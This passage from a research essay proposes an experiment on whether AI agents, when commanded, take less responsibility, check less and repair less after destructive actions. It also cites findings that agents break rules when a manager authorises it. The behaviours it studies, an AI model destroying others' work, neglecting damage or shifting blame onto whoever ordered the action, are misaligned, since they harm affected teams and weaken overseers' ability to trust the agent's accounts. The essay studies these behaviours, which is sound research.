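*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closer to separating a neutral instruction from a command. It presents a rule as an order, as information or as something left to the agent's discretion. Some models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3.5, followed the rule almost regardless of whether it used "must" or "should", while compliance by Grok and DeepSeek depended heavily on the wording. Compliance fell sharply when a manager authorised breaking the rule. This paper, too, measured what the agents did, not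 whose action they took it to be.

### A proposed test

The experiment proposed here would fill this gap. An agent in a simulated company has to finish a report, but another program is using the computer it needs. The agent can cancel that program or wait and deliver the report late. In the harmful version, cancelling destroys several hours of another team's work. In the harmless version, the program is an abandoned copy that nobody needs. In both, cancelling also leaves a damaged file, which the agent can find and repair if it looks.

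The agent would receive one of three messages of equal length:

- **Free choice:** it may cancel the program or wait, as it sees fit.
- **Neutral instruction:** the task sheet lists cancelling as the next step.
- **Command:** a director orders it to cancel and insists on obedience.

The experimenters would score checking (whether the agent inspects the results without being asked), repair (whether it fixes the damaged file or warns the people affected), and self-attribution. To measure self-attribution, they would ask what caused the damage and, separately, who is responsible for it. They should ask a copy of the agent made just after the action, because the questions could prompt a repair.

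An order could change how much the agent checks and repairs simply because of the information it conveys. The agent might infer that the director has already considered the consequences, or does not want the agent to touch anything else. All three messages should therefore state that nobody has looked into the consequences and that the agent may inspect and repair any file. An obedient agent could repair the damaged file without defying the order, because the repair would not undo the cancellation.

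Free choice creates a selection problem here, as it does in the shock experiments, because an agent may cancel mainly in the runs in which it thinks least about the other team. Experimenters can handle this better with agents than with people, because they can start an agent from exactly the same text hundreds of times. They could first find situations in which the agent nearly always cancels when free to choose, and compare free and commanded cancelling there. They could then order it to cancel in situations where it nearly always waits, to see what happens when an order goes against its usual choice.

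If a command lowered the rate of repair from 60% to 50%, the experiment would need about 390 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six conditions would require about 2,300 runs, fewer than Pihlakas and Dagohoy carried out. The runs should cover dozens of different situations, since hundreds of repeats of one story would show only how agents respond to that story.

### Learned talk of following orders

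Language models are trained on human writing, which includes accounts of Milgram's experiments and the Nuremberg trials, and many versions of the excuse "I was only following orders". A model that blames whoever gave the order may just be repeating a common human answer. Developers may also have trained the model to accept responsibility, which would make it less likely to do so.

One control is to show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, with the agent's name changed, and ask the same questions. Suppose the acting agent gives itself 80% of the responsibility after a free choice and 40% after a command, and the fresh copy also gives it 80% and 40%. A reader of the transcript could then have given the same answers as the acting agent. If the acting agent instead gave itself 80% and 60%, having performed the action would seem to affect its answers, although ordinary leniency or harshness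 towards itself could also explain the difference.

Checking and repair are less exposed to this problem because nobody has mentioned responsibility when the agent does them. The problem could still affect them, since the same writing also describes subordinates who follow orders and leave others to fix the results. The experimenters could ask another copy of the agent to predict how an agent would behave after each message. If the predictions matched the behaviour, imitation would remain a plausible explanation.

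Researchers could also look for an activation pattern that distinguishes a model's own words from inserted ones in conversations without orders, then check whether it weakens when the agent reads about damage from a commanded action. Comparing free and commanded runs directly would be much less informative, because the resulting pattern might only reflect the presence of an order. The most direct control would be to train a model on text with discussions of obedience and blame removed. This would be expensive, and the removal would probably be incomplete, but a small model might be enough for a first attempt.

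### What the results would say about wanting

The table lists the main possible results. An instructed goal here means the purpose of the order, such as finishing the report on time.

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open about the instructed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less self-attribution under command, same checking and repair | Orders change how the agent describes its actions, perhaps through learned human talk | Whether it wants the goal, since an agent could want it and still name the director as responsible |
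| Less checking and repair under both instruction and command | Being told what to do matters, with or without pressure | Whether it wants the goal or only completes assigned steps |
| Less checking and repair under command alone, mainly after harm | The closest counterpart to an effect of coercion | Whether it rejects the goal, or pursues it keenly and leaves the damage to the director |
| More repair under command | The agent takes more care over the consequences of orders | Whether it cares about the goal, the people affected or the director's approval |
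| No difference on any measure | No counterpart large enough for this test to detect | Whether it wants the goal in all three conditions or in none |

None of these results would settle whether the agent wants the goal, because an agent, like a person, could show weak self-attribution and still want the outcome. A more direct test would be for the director to withdraw the order after the agent has begun to cancel the program, and to say that either course is now acceptable. An agent that then stops was probably acting on the order alone, but one that continues may have adopted the goal or may only be continuing a pattern, as the inserted button presses suggest models can do. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could replace the conversation with a short neutral summary and give the agent a fresh choice. If it still cancelled the program, but stopped doing so once the report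 no longer mattered, that would be good evidence that finishing the report had become the agent's own goal in the functional sense.
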